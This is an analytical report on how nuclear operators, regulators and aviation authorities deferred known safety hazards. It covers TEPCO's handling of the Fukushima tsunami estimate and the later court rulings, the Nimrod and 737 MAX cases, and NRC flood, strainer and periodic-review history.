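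The society's method placed no source of large tsunamis in the part of the ocean trench off Fukushima, because nobody had recorded one there. In July 2002, however, a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could cause a large tsunami anywhere along the trench from Sanriku in the north to Boso, near Tokyo. It put the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at about 20% for the whole area and about 6% for any particular segment.

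The disagreement became pressing for TEPCO after September 2006, when the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, told operators to check their existing plants against a revised safety guide that covered tsunamis. By the end of 2007, TEPCO's tsunami engineers had decided they would have to use the government assessment. In spring 2008, a related company applied a model of the 1896 Meiji Sanriku earthquake to the sea off Fukushima and searched for the conditions that would be worst for the plant. It calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the southern edge of the site, which would have left 5.7 metres of water on the ground where the reactor buildings stood.

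On 10 June 2008 the engineers took this result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. The Tokyo High Court reconstructed the meeting in a 2025 judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, and found that the number surprised Muto and the staff from other departments. The engineers explained that a wall alone would need to be about 10 metres high, on top of the 10-metre-high ground, to keep the water out. Muto asked for more detail on the hazard, the permits for an offshore breakwater and ways to protect equipment.

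He decided on 31 July that TEPCO would ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the government assessment and would keep its existing design wave until the society answered. TEPCO then showed other power companies a paper that set a target of about three years for the society to revise its method and proposed taking whatever measures were possible before then.

The engineers did not think the science required a delay. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* quotes trial testimony in which one of them, Makoto Takao, recalled that he "lost heart". His manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time". Their colleague Toshimichi Kaneto expected the society to confirm that a large wave was possible, because he knew of no technical evidence against it.

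The pending study then became a reason not to prepare. In July 2009 Sakai consulted the manager responsible for the earthquake resistance of equipment, who asked how they could take a problem with an "undetermined tsunami water level" to busy manufacturers. Sakai had to agree. That summer his group also proposed a team from several departments to work on the problem, but this too came to nothing. Earlier that year, at a meeting attended by senior executives, the head of the department had mentioned that some people thought a wave of about 14 metres was possible, but nobody asked him why.

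TEPCO updated its design wave to 6.1 metres in 2009, using newer data on tides and the sea floor, but it kept the society's old method. On 7 March 2011 it met the regulator to discuss the larger estimates. *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012) reports that the meeting lasted 30 or 40 minutes and that TEPCO promised a new assessment of the plant by October. Masaru Kobayashi, the official in charge of earthquake safety, remembered saying that a speedy response was needed if the numbers were true, but the agency ordered nothing. Kageyama describes a briefing paper with projections of about 10 metres. In a separate opinion to a ruling of the Supreme Court of Japan (2025), Justice Koichi Kusano writes that TEPCO finally reported the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March.

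Four days later a wave of about 13 metres flooded the site. The plant lost all six of its external power lines and 12 of its 13 emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

The deferral resembled a temporary one in some ways, since the Society of Civil Engineers was responsible for the study and had a rough date for finishing it. But a late study would not have affected the plant's permission to operate. The plant also lacked interim protection. The High Court found that TEPCO had taken no measures against a wave higher than the plant's 10-metre ground level.

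### How likely the wave seemed

TEPCO had estimates of tsunami frequency as well as height. In 2004 a contractor used a logic tree, which weights rival theories and averages their results. One branch assumed that large tsunamis start only where history records them, and the other that they can start anywhere along the trench. The contractor gave each branch a weight of 0.5 and estimated the frequency of a wave above 10 metres at reactor 4 at slightly under 1 in 100,000 a year. A second analysis, with three branches and newer survey data, gave slightly under 1 in 10,000 a year, but TEPCO received that report only after the accident.

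Expert disagreement can change such an average less than one might expect. In a 2004 survey, seismologists on average gave a weight of 0.6 to the view that a large tsunami could start anywhere and 0.4 to the view that none would start off Fukushima. Swapping those weights would lower the estimate by a third at most. The estimate would have been negligible only if the experts had been nearly certain that no such tsunami could start there.

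TEPCO also knew roughly what such a wave would do. In 2006 a study group run by the regulator assumed water standing one metre above the ground and found that it would enter the buildings and disable the power equipment. TEPCO's *Study Group on Flooding and actions taken in response* (2012) correctly objects that the group never considered how likely the flood was, but TEPCO had its own estimate. Okuyama argues that a flood above the ground would almost always have caused a meltdown. Under the US classes for newer reactors, even the lower estimate would have kept the scenario in the analysis as a beyond-design-basis event.

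TEPCO's published risk figures did not include tsunami risk. Okuyama reports that the company put the frequency of containment failure at reactors 1 to 4 at 1.0 to 1.5 in 100 million a year, counting only accidents that began inside the plant. TEPCO replied that methods for assessing tsunami risk were still under development in 2011, and the High Court agreed that they were not ready for practical use.

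### TEPCO's defence

TEPCO's main argument is that the 15.7-metre figure came from a hypothetical model. A spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the company had done the calculation voluntarily, "assuming severe conditions without reasonable wave source models". The model used an earthquake from another part of the trench because no suitable one had been recorded off Fukushima.

Experts disagreed about the government assessment. The Headquarters itself graded its confidence in the location and probability of such earthquakes as C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D. Before publication, the Cabinet Office had doubted that the assessment could justify large investments, and the government's disaster council later left the Fukushima scenario out of its planning despite some members' objections. The engineers reported the views of two professors to Muto. One wanted TEPCO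 to include the scenario, and the other found it hard to say whether it belonged in the design.

This makes the request for a study reasonable, but it does less to explain why nobody arranged temporary protection or why TEPCO took almost three years to tell the regulator. A senior manager in the department admitted to prosecutors that there had been no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers. He had felt that measures against a 15.7-metre wave would be unrealistic. TEPCO wrote in its 2013 reform plan that waterproofing battery rooms or preparing back-up power might have prevented the worst of the release.

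### What the Japanese courts decided

Victims, shareholders and court-appointed prosecutors have brought cases over the Fukushima accident. *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, covers the cases against executives up to 2025. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* and Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) report the later rulings on compensation.

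| Date | Court | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Acquits three former executives of criminal negligence |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Finds the state not liable to evacuees |
| 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Orders four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Upholds the acquittals |
| January 2024 | Tokyo High Court | Finds the state not liable in another evacuee case |
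| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Upholds the acquittals of the two surviving defendants |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Cancels the 13.3 trillion yen order |
| January 2026 | Supreme Court | Dismisses appeals in nine evacuee cases |
| October 2026 | Sendai High Court | Again orders TEPCO to pay damages |

The cases against the executives depended on whether they could have foreseen a wave higher than the plant's 10-metre ground level. In the criminal case, nobody could show that TEPCO would have finished a sea wall by March 2011, so the prosecution argued that the executives should have shut the plant down. The judges therefore looked for evidence strong enough to justify a shutdown. The Supreme Court saw no reason to overturn the lower courts' finding that the government assessment did not establish such a wave as a realistic prospect, given its low confidence grade and limited acceptance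 by public bodies.

In the shareholders' case, the Tokyo High Court reasoned that if the directors had to expect the wave at any time, they would have had to shut down the reactors while a wall was built. But the Fukushima Daiichi and Daini plants produced electricity equal to about 23% of demand in TEPCO's area. To shut them down, the directors would have needed grounds that could also convince people worried about power supplies and prices. The High Court thought the assessment deserved respect but did not provide such grounds. The District Court had considered the same assessment reliable enough to oblige the directors to act.

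The standard of proof is high because the High Court tied foreseeability to the most expensive response. The shareholders argued that TEPCO could have made the buildings watertight in about two years. The judges answered that engineers at the time would have started with walls and breakwaters, and would not have relied on watertight buildings alone against water three to five metres deep. Okuyama disagrees and lists cheaper measures, such as sealed doors, portable power supplies and trained staff. The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, objected more broadly that if liability requires a reliable prediction, nobody can be liable, because predicting earthquakes and tsunamis is still impossible (IMPO, *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*).

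Justice Kusano agreed with the acquittals but thought the prosecution had overlooked a simpler failure. In his view, TEPCO had a duty to report the 2008 estimate to the government promptly. The government could then have ordered protection against the estimated wave. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months, and could not have restarted until TEPCO complied. All the threatened reactors might therefore have been shut down by March 2011, although he acknowledged the government might not have given the order promptly.

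The evacuees' cases add little on foreseeability. Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable for the damage they cause regardless of fault, so TEPCO can owe compensation even for a tsunami that nobody could have predicted. The claims against the state failed largely on causation. In 2022 the Supreme Court majority reasoned that a wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from more directions. According to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice (2024), the judges in the January 2024 case similarly did not find that a government order would have prevented the accident.

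The courts have rejected personal liability for the executives without deciding whether the deferral was a good way to handle the risk.

### Hazards left open on the Nimrod

The Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft, had been in service for decades before anyone wrote a safety case for it. BAE Systems prepared one between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* gives the cost as £400,000.

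*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards on its list for the Nimrod aircraft "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, and both included H73, a catastrophic fire around the ducts that carried hot air through the aircraft. Nobody assessed H73 properly.

The hazard log contained H73, but the people who had to decide whether the aircraft was safe did not learn at the handover how much work remained. According to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems gave the ministry's project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression in 2004 that it had properly completed the task. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, and the inquiry considered this a missed warning.

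On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the physical cause as leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised.

TEPCO's executives discussed the large wave and chose to wait, but on the Nimrod nobody openly decided to postpone hazard H73. It had no credible estimate, no due date and no interim protection, and once the safety case looked finished, nobody had a reason to ask for them.

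### The interim risk estimate for the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing began to rewrite the software, and on 7 November the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to recognise the problem and switch off the motors that MCAS used.

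In early December the FAA estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, which it expected to grow to some 4,800 aircraft flying over several decades. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and later said it expected to make the changes mandatory by April 2019.

The estimate of fifteen crashes covered decades, but the delay was meant to last months. If each aircraft flies for 25 years, the fleet would accumulate 4,800 × 25 = 120,000 aircraft-years, with one crash in about 8,000. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying in early 2019. Between the start of December and the end of April, they would accumulate at most about 170 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash would be roughly 2%.

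That low figure depended on how pilots would respond. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the congressional committee that released the analysis in December 2019, said the FAA had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within seconds, amid a confusing set of alarms. If only 90 did, the risk would be ten times as high. The fleet's short record was another reason to doubt the figure, since there had already been one crash in at most a few hundred aircraft-years. At a rate of one crash per 300 aircraft-years, the chance of another by the end of April would have been over 40%. One crash is too few to establish a rate, but it meant that the case for continued flight depended almost entirely on the new directive.

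On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board. The crew switched off the motors that move the tail surface, as the directive instructed, but could not move the surface back by hand at the speed they were flying, and MCAS later activated again. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. It approved the revised software in November 2020, after a much wider review than it had planned.

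On paper, this deferral was better than the other two. Boeing was responsible for the repair, the FAA had a target date, and pilots had a set of written instructions to follow in the meantime. It failed because the instructions did not provide enough protection, and nobody had tested them realistically with ordinary crews.

### Work finished in time at Tokai Daini and Fort Calhoun

The Tokai Daini nuclear plant lies on the same coast as Fukushima Daiichi, farther south. Its owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after the local prefecture published a new tsunami assessment in 2007. The 2011 wave was a little over 5 metres high there, so it would have overtopped the old wall. Workers had not quite finished sealing the openings in the new wall, so water got in and disabled one of the three pumps that cooled the emergency generators.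 The plant had lost external power, but the two generators that still had cooling kept the reactor cooling systems running.

In August 2008 the company's executives also approved work on measures against the larger scenario that TEPCO had deferred, a wave based on the government assessment. In internal discussions about TEPCO's plan, someone asked whether it was all right to put things off like this. The company went along with the plan for its report to the regulator, but between December 2008 and September 2009 it built an embankment and fitted waterproof doors and shutters. Okuyama gives the cost of the building work as 33 million yen, a tiny sum for a nuclear plant. These measures are weak evidence of what TEPCO could have achieved, because the 2011 tsunami never reached the ground on which Tokai Daini's main buildings stand, and the High Court judged the doors inadequate as waterproofing.

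*The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) compares the four nuclear plants that the tsunami hit. Heights are in metres, and those for Tokai Daini are measured from a slightly different reference level.

| Plant | Highest wave expected before 2011 | Wave in 2011 | Height of site | Emergency generators damaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Onagawa | 13.6 | 13 | 14.8 | 2 of 8 |
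| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 | 13 | 10–13 | 12 of 13 |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.0 | 9 | 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Tokai Daini | 5.7 | 5 | 8 | 1 of 3 |

The Onagawa plant faced about the same wave as Fukushima Daiichi but suffered little damage, mainly because it stood on higher ground. Synolakis and Kânoğlu could not explain why plants so close together had prepared for such different waves. They argue that TEPCO's hazard analysis contained mistakes that almost no experienced tsunami engineer would have made, and that an international review could have prevented the accident.

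At Fort Calhoun, a nuclear plant beside the Missouri River in Nebraska, the pressure to finish the flood protection came from the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The plant's licensing basis called for protection against floods up to 1,014 feet above sea level. NRC inspectors found that the plan, which relied partly on stacking sandbags on top of floodgates, might fail above about 1,008 feet. The owner disputed how serious this was. In October 2010 the NRC rated the problem "yellow", its second-highest level, used for problems that add between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 to the yearly frequency of core damage. The owner then improved the floodgates and sealed openings in the buildings.

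The river surrounded the plant in June 2011. A machine punctured a temporary water-filled barrier, which collapsed, and the plant briefly ran on emergency generators, but the water stayed out of the main safety buildings. The reactor had already been shut down for refuelling in April, which reduced the danger. The flood also peaked at about 1,007 feet, just below the level at which the inspectors had doubted the old plan, so the repairs may have made less difference than their timing suggests. The case still shows that a regulator can get a disputed, low-probability problem fixed within about a year. The work was finished before the US flooding reviews that followed Fukushima.

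### Why accidents cannot show how often deferrals end badly

Working backwards from an accident is a good way to find out how a deferral failed. At Fukushima, investigators could trace how waiting for a study stopped other departments from preparing, and on the Nimrod they could follow a single hazard from the log to the handover. An engineer can look for the same patterns in a plant that has never had an accident.

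Accident investigations cannot show how risky deferrals are in general. Suppose investigators examine 20 accidents and find that somebody had postponed dealing with the relevant hazard in 18 of them. Those 18 would be 18% of all deferrals if the industry had made 100 in that period, but 0.18% if it had made 10,000. The accident reports would be identical in both cases, because they leave out the deferrals that ended harmlessly and the ones that engineers later resolved.

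Hindsight also makes the relevant warning look more prominent than it was. We now know that H73 mattered, but in 2004 it was one of many unfinished entries. In 2008, TEPCO's managers were dealing with an earthquake at another plant as well as the tsunami estimate. This does not excuse either decision, but a fair test is whether someone could have identified the fatal hazard using only the information available at the time.

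Success stories have a similar bias. Tokai Daini's wall is well known because the tsunami was higher than the old wall and lower than the new one. If the tsunami had come 50 years later, the wall might have looked like wasted money, and few people outside the company would have heard of it.

The comparison of the four Japanese plants is less vulnerable to this problem because it includes plants that were hit by the tsunami, whether or not they survived. But four plants are too few to separate the effect of preparation from the effects of site height and wave height. Estimating how often deferrals end badly would require a list of postponed hazards drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, and a record of what happened to each.

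## What became of hazards that nuclear regulators set aside for later

Nuclear regulators keep lists of the hazards they postpone. They usually give each hazard a number, write to the companies concerned and file the answers, whether or not the hazard ever occurs. Anyone can trace a hazard from registration to closure and check what the regulator meant by "closed".

### Recalculated floods and earthquakes at US plants

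In July 2011 a task force of senior NRC officials reported on what the Fukushima accident meant for American reactors. It saw no imminent risk in letting them run, but recommended that every operator recalculate the floods and earthquakes its site could face and, where necessary, update the plant's design basis. The NRC staff then sorted the proposals into three tiers (NRC, 2019). Work in the first tier would start without unnecessary delay. The second tier needed more technical assessment or scarce specialists, and the third depended on longer studies or on other tasks finishing first.

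The flood and earthquake work went into the first tier. On 12 March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to prepare to cool its reactor and spent fuel indefinitely without its permanently installed AC power sources. Operators bought portable pumps, generators and hoses, which the industry calls FLEX equipment. The same day, the NRC formally asked operators to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with the methods it uses for new plants.

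In the first phase of the request, operators would do the calculations, and in the second the NRC would decide whether to demand changes. According to the NRC's *Treatment of Reevaluated Flood Hazard Information* (2019), the new figures did not revise a plant's design basis. An operator could therefore keep running a plant whose calculated flood level was well above its barriers until the second phase. The NRC thus deferred the hazard, with the FLEX equipment as interim protection.

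The results were worse than the old design figures implied. In a discussion paper, the staff of the NRC (2019) reported that only six of about 60 sites had every type of flood within their design basis. At 38 sites, the recalculated earthquake exceeded the design level at the frequencies of shaking that matter most for buildings. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Could Fukushima Happen Here?* (2019) broke down the flood results using letters between the NRC and plant owners:

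| Flood risk that the plant was not designed for | Plants |
| --- | --- |
| Any type | 54 |
| Intense rain on the site | 53 |
| Rivers and streams | 25 |
| Storm surge | 19 |
| Three or more types | 19 |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) gives a lower share, roughly two-thirds of plants. It also reports that the recalculated flood level from rain at the Palisades plant in Michigan was more than 25 feet above the original design level.

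The old design figures were out of date almost everywhere, but the counts do not measure how many plants were in danger, because a plant may have margin to spare and the methods for new plants include deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The 25 feet at Palisades is the difference between two calculated water levels, not the depth of water expected at the reactor's doors.

### The draft rule of 2016 and the vote of 2019

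The NRC's staff planned to make the emergency measures permanent through a new rule. Victor McCree, the agency's most senior staff official, sent the commissioners a draft in December 2016. *Draft Final Rule* (McCree, 2016) would have required operators to make their FLEX plans work under the recalculated floods and earthquakes, but would have given them some freedom in how to do this. For example, when planning for a particular flood, an operator could have counted on any equipment that the water would not reach, and would not have had to assume a total loss of power.

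A marked-up draft of the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* estimated the one-time cost to the whole industry at about $128 million, plus $1.2 million a year. Most of the cost came from addressing the recalculated hazards.

After two years, the commissioners voted 3–2 on 24 January 2019 for a much shorter rule. It kept the requirements for FLEX equipment and spent fuel pool gauges but removed the duty to address the recalculated hazards. Operators had to give the equipment "reasonable protection" only against events as large as those in the plant's original design basis. The commissioners also removed separate requirements for staffing, communications and drills. The estimated one-time cost fell to $7.2 million.

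The three commissioners in the majority, Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright, relied on the Backfit Rule, which limits the NRC's power to impose new requirements on plants it has already licensed. Broadly, the NRC must show that a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or that it would substantially improve safety and be worth its cost. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*, the majority supported only the provisions that the staff's analysis had shown to comply with the Backfit Rule.

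The published rule gives a more technical reason. The NRC asks applicants for new plants to use cautious methods because the results will determine what they build. The original calculations for existing plants also used pessimistic assumptions, which gave those plants their safety margin. The majority thought a higher hazard estimate from a newer method did not prove that an existing plant lacked adequate protection.

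The majority also pointed out that the NRC could still act plant by plant. The commissioners told the staff to continue the reviews and decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke any licence in light of the new hazards (Vietti-Cook, 2019, *Staff Requirements*).

Commissioner Jeff Baran called the decision "a complete U-turn". In a letter to senators, published by the NRC (2019), he wrote that the commission had repeatedly and unanimously found the updated standards necessary for adequate protection. He argued that the plant-by-plant powers were separate requirements, never meant to replace the rule. He also objected that many flood estimates were decades old and did not account for climate change. Stephen Burns, the other dissenter, said that the Fukushima accident had resulted directly from a failure to act on new knowledge about natural hazards.

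Baran added that no public comment had questioned the need to protect the equipment from the new hazards. The NRC's summary of the comments is consistent with this. Commenters had asked the NRC to move the requirement to protect the equipment to a different paragraph of the rule, to give operators more choice about how to comply, and the staff did so in 2016. The majority agreed that operators needed flexibility, but removed the requirement altogether.

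Cost seems a weak argument for removing it. The two estimates differ by about $121 million, or 3% of the more than $4 billion that the industry's trade association says plants have spent on extra equipment since they were built. The majority's point about pessimistic methods is stronger, because it explains why a plant might exceed its design figure without being unsafe.

However, the FLEX equipment is meant for events that exceed the design basis. If an operator protects its portable pumps only up to the design flood, a higher flood could overcome both the plant's barrier and the pumps. The same dependence made core damage as frequent as the flood itself in the earlier event-tree example. The majority relied on the plant-by-plant reviews to find any site where this could happen.

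### What the plant-by-plant reviews led to

The staff had been relying on the rule in those reviews. In March 2015 the commissioners told them that, when deciding whether a plant needed further changes, they should take into account that operators were protecting their FLEX equipment from the recalculated floods. The January 2019 vote removed the general duty to provide that protection.

The staff then had to establish which promised improvements operators still intended to make. Some operators had described improvements in their submissions without recording them as formal commitments, because they expected the rule to make the changes compulsory. The staff identified 21 sites where it needed to ask the operator about its plans. The options it listed for operators included not carrying out the commitments, in which case the staff would assess the effect on safety.

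Even a formal commitment is weaker than a requirement, because the operator can change the commitment under an agreed procedure and notify the NRC, sometimes in a later summary report. Under NRC policy, the staff therefore may not rely on commitments where adequate protection of the public is in question.

The staff resolved all 21 cases within six months. The table shows how it classified the sites' flood reviews.

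| Status of flood review | February 2019 | August 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further information or action needed | 26 | 47 |
| Staff needs to know more | 21 | 0 |
| Review still under way or expected | 9 | 8 |
| Postponed because the plant was due to close | 5 | 3 |

By 8 January 2021, almost nine years after the original request, NRC staff had finished every review for which operators had submitted reports. The NRC's *Post Fukushima Flooding and Seismic Hazard Reevaluation Status* (2021) lists 45 sites with a limited flood evaluation, 6 with a fuller one and 15 with a probabilistic risk assessment for earthquakes. Operators no longer had to submit separate assessments of whether FLEX plans would work under the reevaluated hazards, and the staff had stopped reviewing them.

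The flood reviews for the 47 sites in the August 2019 letter ended without any new demand from the NRC. By late 2019 the NRC had also completed seven of the earthquake risk reviews and concluded that no further regulatory action was needed for any of them.

Some operators strengthened equipment to withstand shaking of up to twice the design earthquake. Others planned to move portable pumps into position when forecasters warned of a flood. In the FLEX assessments that the staff completed before the vote, most operators showed that the new floods would not affect their plans, or that minor changes would be enough. Most of those changes were already in place.

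The 2019 vote probably had less practical effect than the wording of the rule suggests, because most plants had already done the work while they expected it to become compulsory. But the vote left them without a general legal duty to maintain it. The reviews also relied on hazard estimates that operators made in the 2010s, and the NRC set no date for redoing them.

A related scenario stayed open throughout. Thomas Popik had petitioned the NRC to make plants keep their spent fuel pools cool through a long power cut caused by a solar storm. In 2012 the agency agreed to consider the issue and closed the petition's docket. In 2019 it wrote that the new rule addressed part of the problem and that it would deal with the rest after finishing the rule, but it gave no date. The unresolved part was then a standing gap, meaning that someone had identified the scenario and an agency was responsible for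 it, but nothing was in place to end the delay.

### Clogged strainers, from 1979 to 2019

The NRC's generic issues programme tracks safety problems that may affect many plants. One of its longest-running entries, GSI-191, concerns pressurised-water reactors, the most common type in the US. If a large pipe breaks in one, the escaping water and steam can tear insulation and paint from nearby surfaces. The emergency pumps eventually draw water through a strainer from the pool that collects at the bottom of the building. Debris can block the strainer and cut off water to the pumps. Fine fibres can also pass through the strainer and block the flow of water around the fuel.

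The NRC's *Issue 191* gives the history of the problem:

| Year | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1979 | The NRC declares sump blockage an unresolved safety issue |
| 1985 | It resolves the issue with new guidance and a letter to operators |
| 1996 | It opens GSI-191 after research on another reactor type reveals new ways to fail |
| 2001 | Calculations for 69 representative cases show that the concern is credible |
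| 2003 | The NRC asks operators to confirm compliance or describe interim measures |
| 2004 | It asks operators to evaluate their strainers and propose a schedule |
| 2012 | The commissioners approve three ways to close the issue |
| 2019 | The NRC closes GSI-191 |

In September 1996 the NRC classed GSI-191 as "nearly-resolved" because there was a plan to address it. Two years later the NRC gave the issue high priority, and the remaining work took more than two decades. The NRC did not request interim measures until 2003. If the 69 cases roughly match the number of reactors, the fleet ran for nearly 500 reactor-years between the opening of GSI-191 and that request.

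The main physical repair came well before the issue was closed. By September 2005 operators had committed to modifying the strainers at every plant except three, where they had recently been modified. Most of the later delay came from doubts about whether the larger strainers were enough. Tests completed in 2005 showed that chemicals in the water could form solids and add to the blockage. In March 2010 the staff rejected a set of industry tests offered as evidence that a pipe break would produce less debris.

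A month later, industry representatives proposed closing the issue, arguing that operators would probably notice a leak before a large pipe broke. The staff refused. Slides from that month, in the NRC's *Generic Safety Issue 191, PWR Sump Performance* (2010), list closure in 2010 as the goal. Missing the goal did not automatically affect any plant's permission to operate.

The options approved in 2012 allowed plants to proceed at different speeds. An operator could close the matter with existing methods by showing that less than 15 grams of fibre would reach each fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods). Nine sites did this between December 2013 and May 2016. Operators with more troublesome insulation could take longer to run new tests or calculate the risk, but they had to add protective measures in the meantime, which made this deferral better than the original one.

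In July 2019 the NRC closed GSI-191 because all the affected plants had installed larger strainers, and left the remaining questions to be handled plant by plant. Its history of the issue lists a dozen sites, besides three that planned to close, where it was still unresolved whether water could be blocked inside the reactor. The agency held a webinar that month on the closure "and remaining actions". It was also still reviewing a method for calculating how much fibre a core could tolerate. The NRC's *Generic Issue Management Control System Report* attributes the delay in that review to slow answers from the industry and the complexity of the method.

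No US reactor suffered a large pipe break during these four decades, so accident investigators had no occasion to examine the strainers. The problem is known only because the NRC kept a record of it. That record shows that an issue can have a number, a high priority and a responsible office for 20 years and still lack a binding end date. GSI-191 was unusually difficult, however, so its history can't be used to estimate how long a typical generic issue takes.

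Another entry in the programme, opened in 2005, concerned new earthquake estimates for the central and eastern US. According to the NRC's *Issue 199*, the agency considered the plants safe but wanted further analysis. About six years later, the Fukushima accident led the NRC to request new calculations from every plant, and it handled the issue through that request.

### Work postponed because a plant was due to close

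The NRC has also let operators postpone or drop work on reactors that would soon shut down, since an expensive study has little value if the plant closes before anyone can use the results. But owners can change their plans. In August 2019, three sites still had flood reviews on hold because of planned shutdowns, and the owners of two had just told the NRC that they would keep them operating. NRC staff expected to restart both reviews.

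In February 2017 the NRC told the owner of the Palisades plant that no further action was needed on the strainer letter, because the plant was due to close the next year. The owner later moved the closure to 2022, and the NRC also let it postpone its remaining flood and earthquake work until after that date. Palisades shut in 2022, but a new owner decided to restart it, and in August 2025 the NRC allowed it to return to operating status, which removed the original reason for setting the work aside.

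The staff had said in its 2019 discussion paper that it would revisit a postponement if a plant stayed open longer than expected. That is a usable trigger, but someone still has to connect the new decision to keep the plant open with a letter written years earlier.

### Design findings in Britain

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses new reactor designs before a company builds them, in a process called generic design assessment (GDA). Much of the detailed engineering is unfinished at this stage, so the assessors expect to leave questions open. They call a question a "GDA issue" if it must be resolved before the design can receive final approval. Otherwise it is an "assessment finding", which passes to the company that later builds and operates the reactor.

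In December 2011 the regulators gave interim approval to two designs. The UK EPR, from the French companies EDF and Areva, had 31 GDA issues outstanding, and Westinghouse's AP1000 had 51. EDF and Areva resolved theirs and received final approval in December 2012. Westinghouse paused its work because it had no British customer, resumed in 2014 and received approval in March 2017. The delay did not make the public less safe, because nobody could build the reactor in Britain while the issues remained open.

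The assessment findings are more numerous, with several hundred for the UK EPR alone. ONR's reports on the two designs tie each finding to a stage of the project, such as pouring the first safety-related concrete, bringing fuel to the site or loading it into the reactor. The regulator can refuse consent for the next stage if the company has not done enough on its findings, and a company with thousands of workers on site has a strong reason to avoid a refusal.

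Only part of this system has been fully tested. At Hinkley Point C in Somerset, where EDF is building two EPRs, ONR gave consent for the first reactor's main concrete base in November 2018. But EDF has not yet loaded fuel, so the findings tied to that stage are not yet due. The AP1000 findings have no builder to address them, because the project to build the design in Cumbria collapsed in 2018. This does no harm while nobody is building the reactor in Britain, and any future builder would have to address the findings.

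The British approach has a weakness even with its deadlines, because changing a finished building can cost far more than changing a drawing. If a finding turns out to require thicker walls after the concrete has set, both the company and the regulator will feel pressure to accept an argument that the existing walls are good enough.

### Reviews every ten years

A periodic safety review is a scheduled reassessment of a whole plant against current knowledge and standards, usually every ten years. In Britain, condition 15 of the standard nuclear site licence requires operators to review their safety cases periodically. A 2014 amendment to the European Union's nuclear safety directive requires such reviews in member states at least every ten years.

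The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) divides a review into 14 "safety factors". They include the plant's design, the condition and ageing of its equipment, hazard analysis and probabilistic risk assessment. Others cover staff, procedures, emergency planning, and lessons from research and other plants. The operator compares the plant with modern standards, ranks the shortcomings and proposes improvements. The operator also has to justify old flood estimates again, even if nobody has questioned them.

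Such reviews can lead to expensive changes. In February 2021 the French nuclear regulator set conditions for 32 of EDF's oldest reactors to run beyond their fourth ten-year review, which falls at around 40 years of operation. Designers in the 1970s had made no special provision for a molten core escaping from the reactor vessel. EDF now has to install systems to spread and cool the molten material on the floor beneath the vessel, so that it doesn't eat through the concrete. The regulator compared the old reactors with the new EPR and set deadlines for the work.

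Someone still has to enforce a review's conclusions. By 1998 a reassessment had shown EDF that the dyke around its Blayais plant, on the Gironde estuary, needed to be higher, but the date for the work was easy to change, and EDF put it off until 2002. In December 1999 a storm drove water over the dyke and flooded parts of the site, including some safety equipment, though the reactors stayed safe.

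The US has no equivalent requirement. The NRC has argued that it achieves the same result continuously, through resident inspectors, maintenance rules, the generic issues programme and plant-specific orders. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned for a rule requiring operators to reassess flood and earthquake dangers every ten years. The NRC rejected the petition in February 2019, two weeks after the vote on the FLEX rule, as ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Rejects Petition on Nuclear Plant Safety Assessments* (2019) reports. The 2011 task force had recommended about the same interval.

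The results of the 2012 request weigh against the NRC's argument on natural hazards. The new calculations exceeded the design basis at nearly every site, which should not have happened if continuous oversight had kept the figures up to date. The NRC acknowledges that earlier reviews of licensed plants had sometimes found the same thing. Licence renewal does not solve the problem either, because it deals mainly with ageing equipment and leaves the original flood estimate in place.

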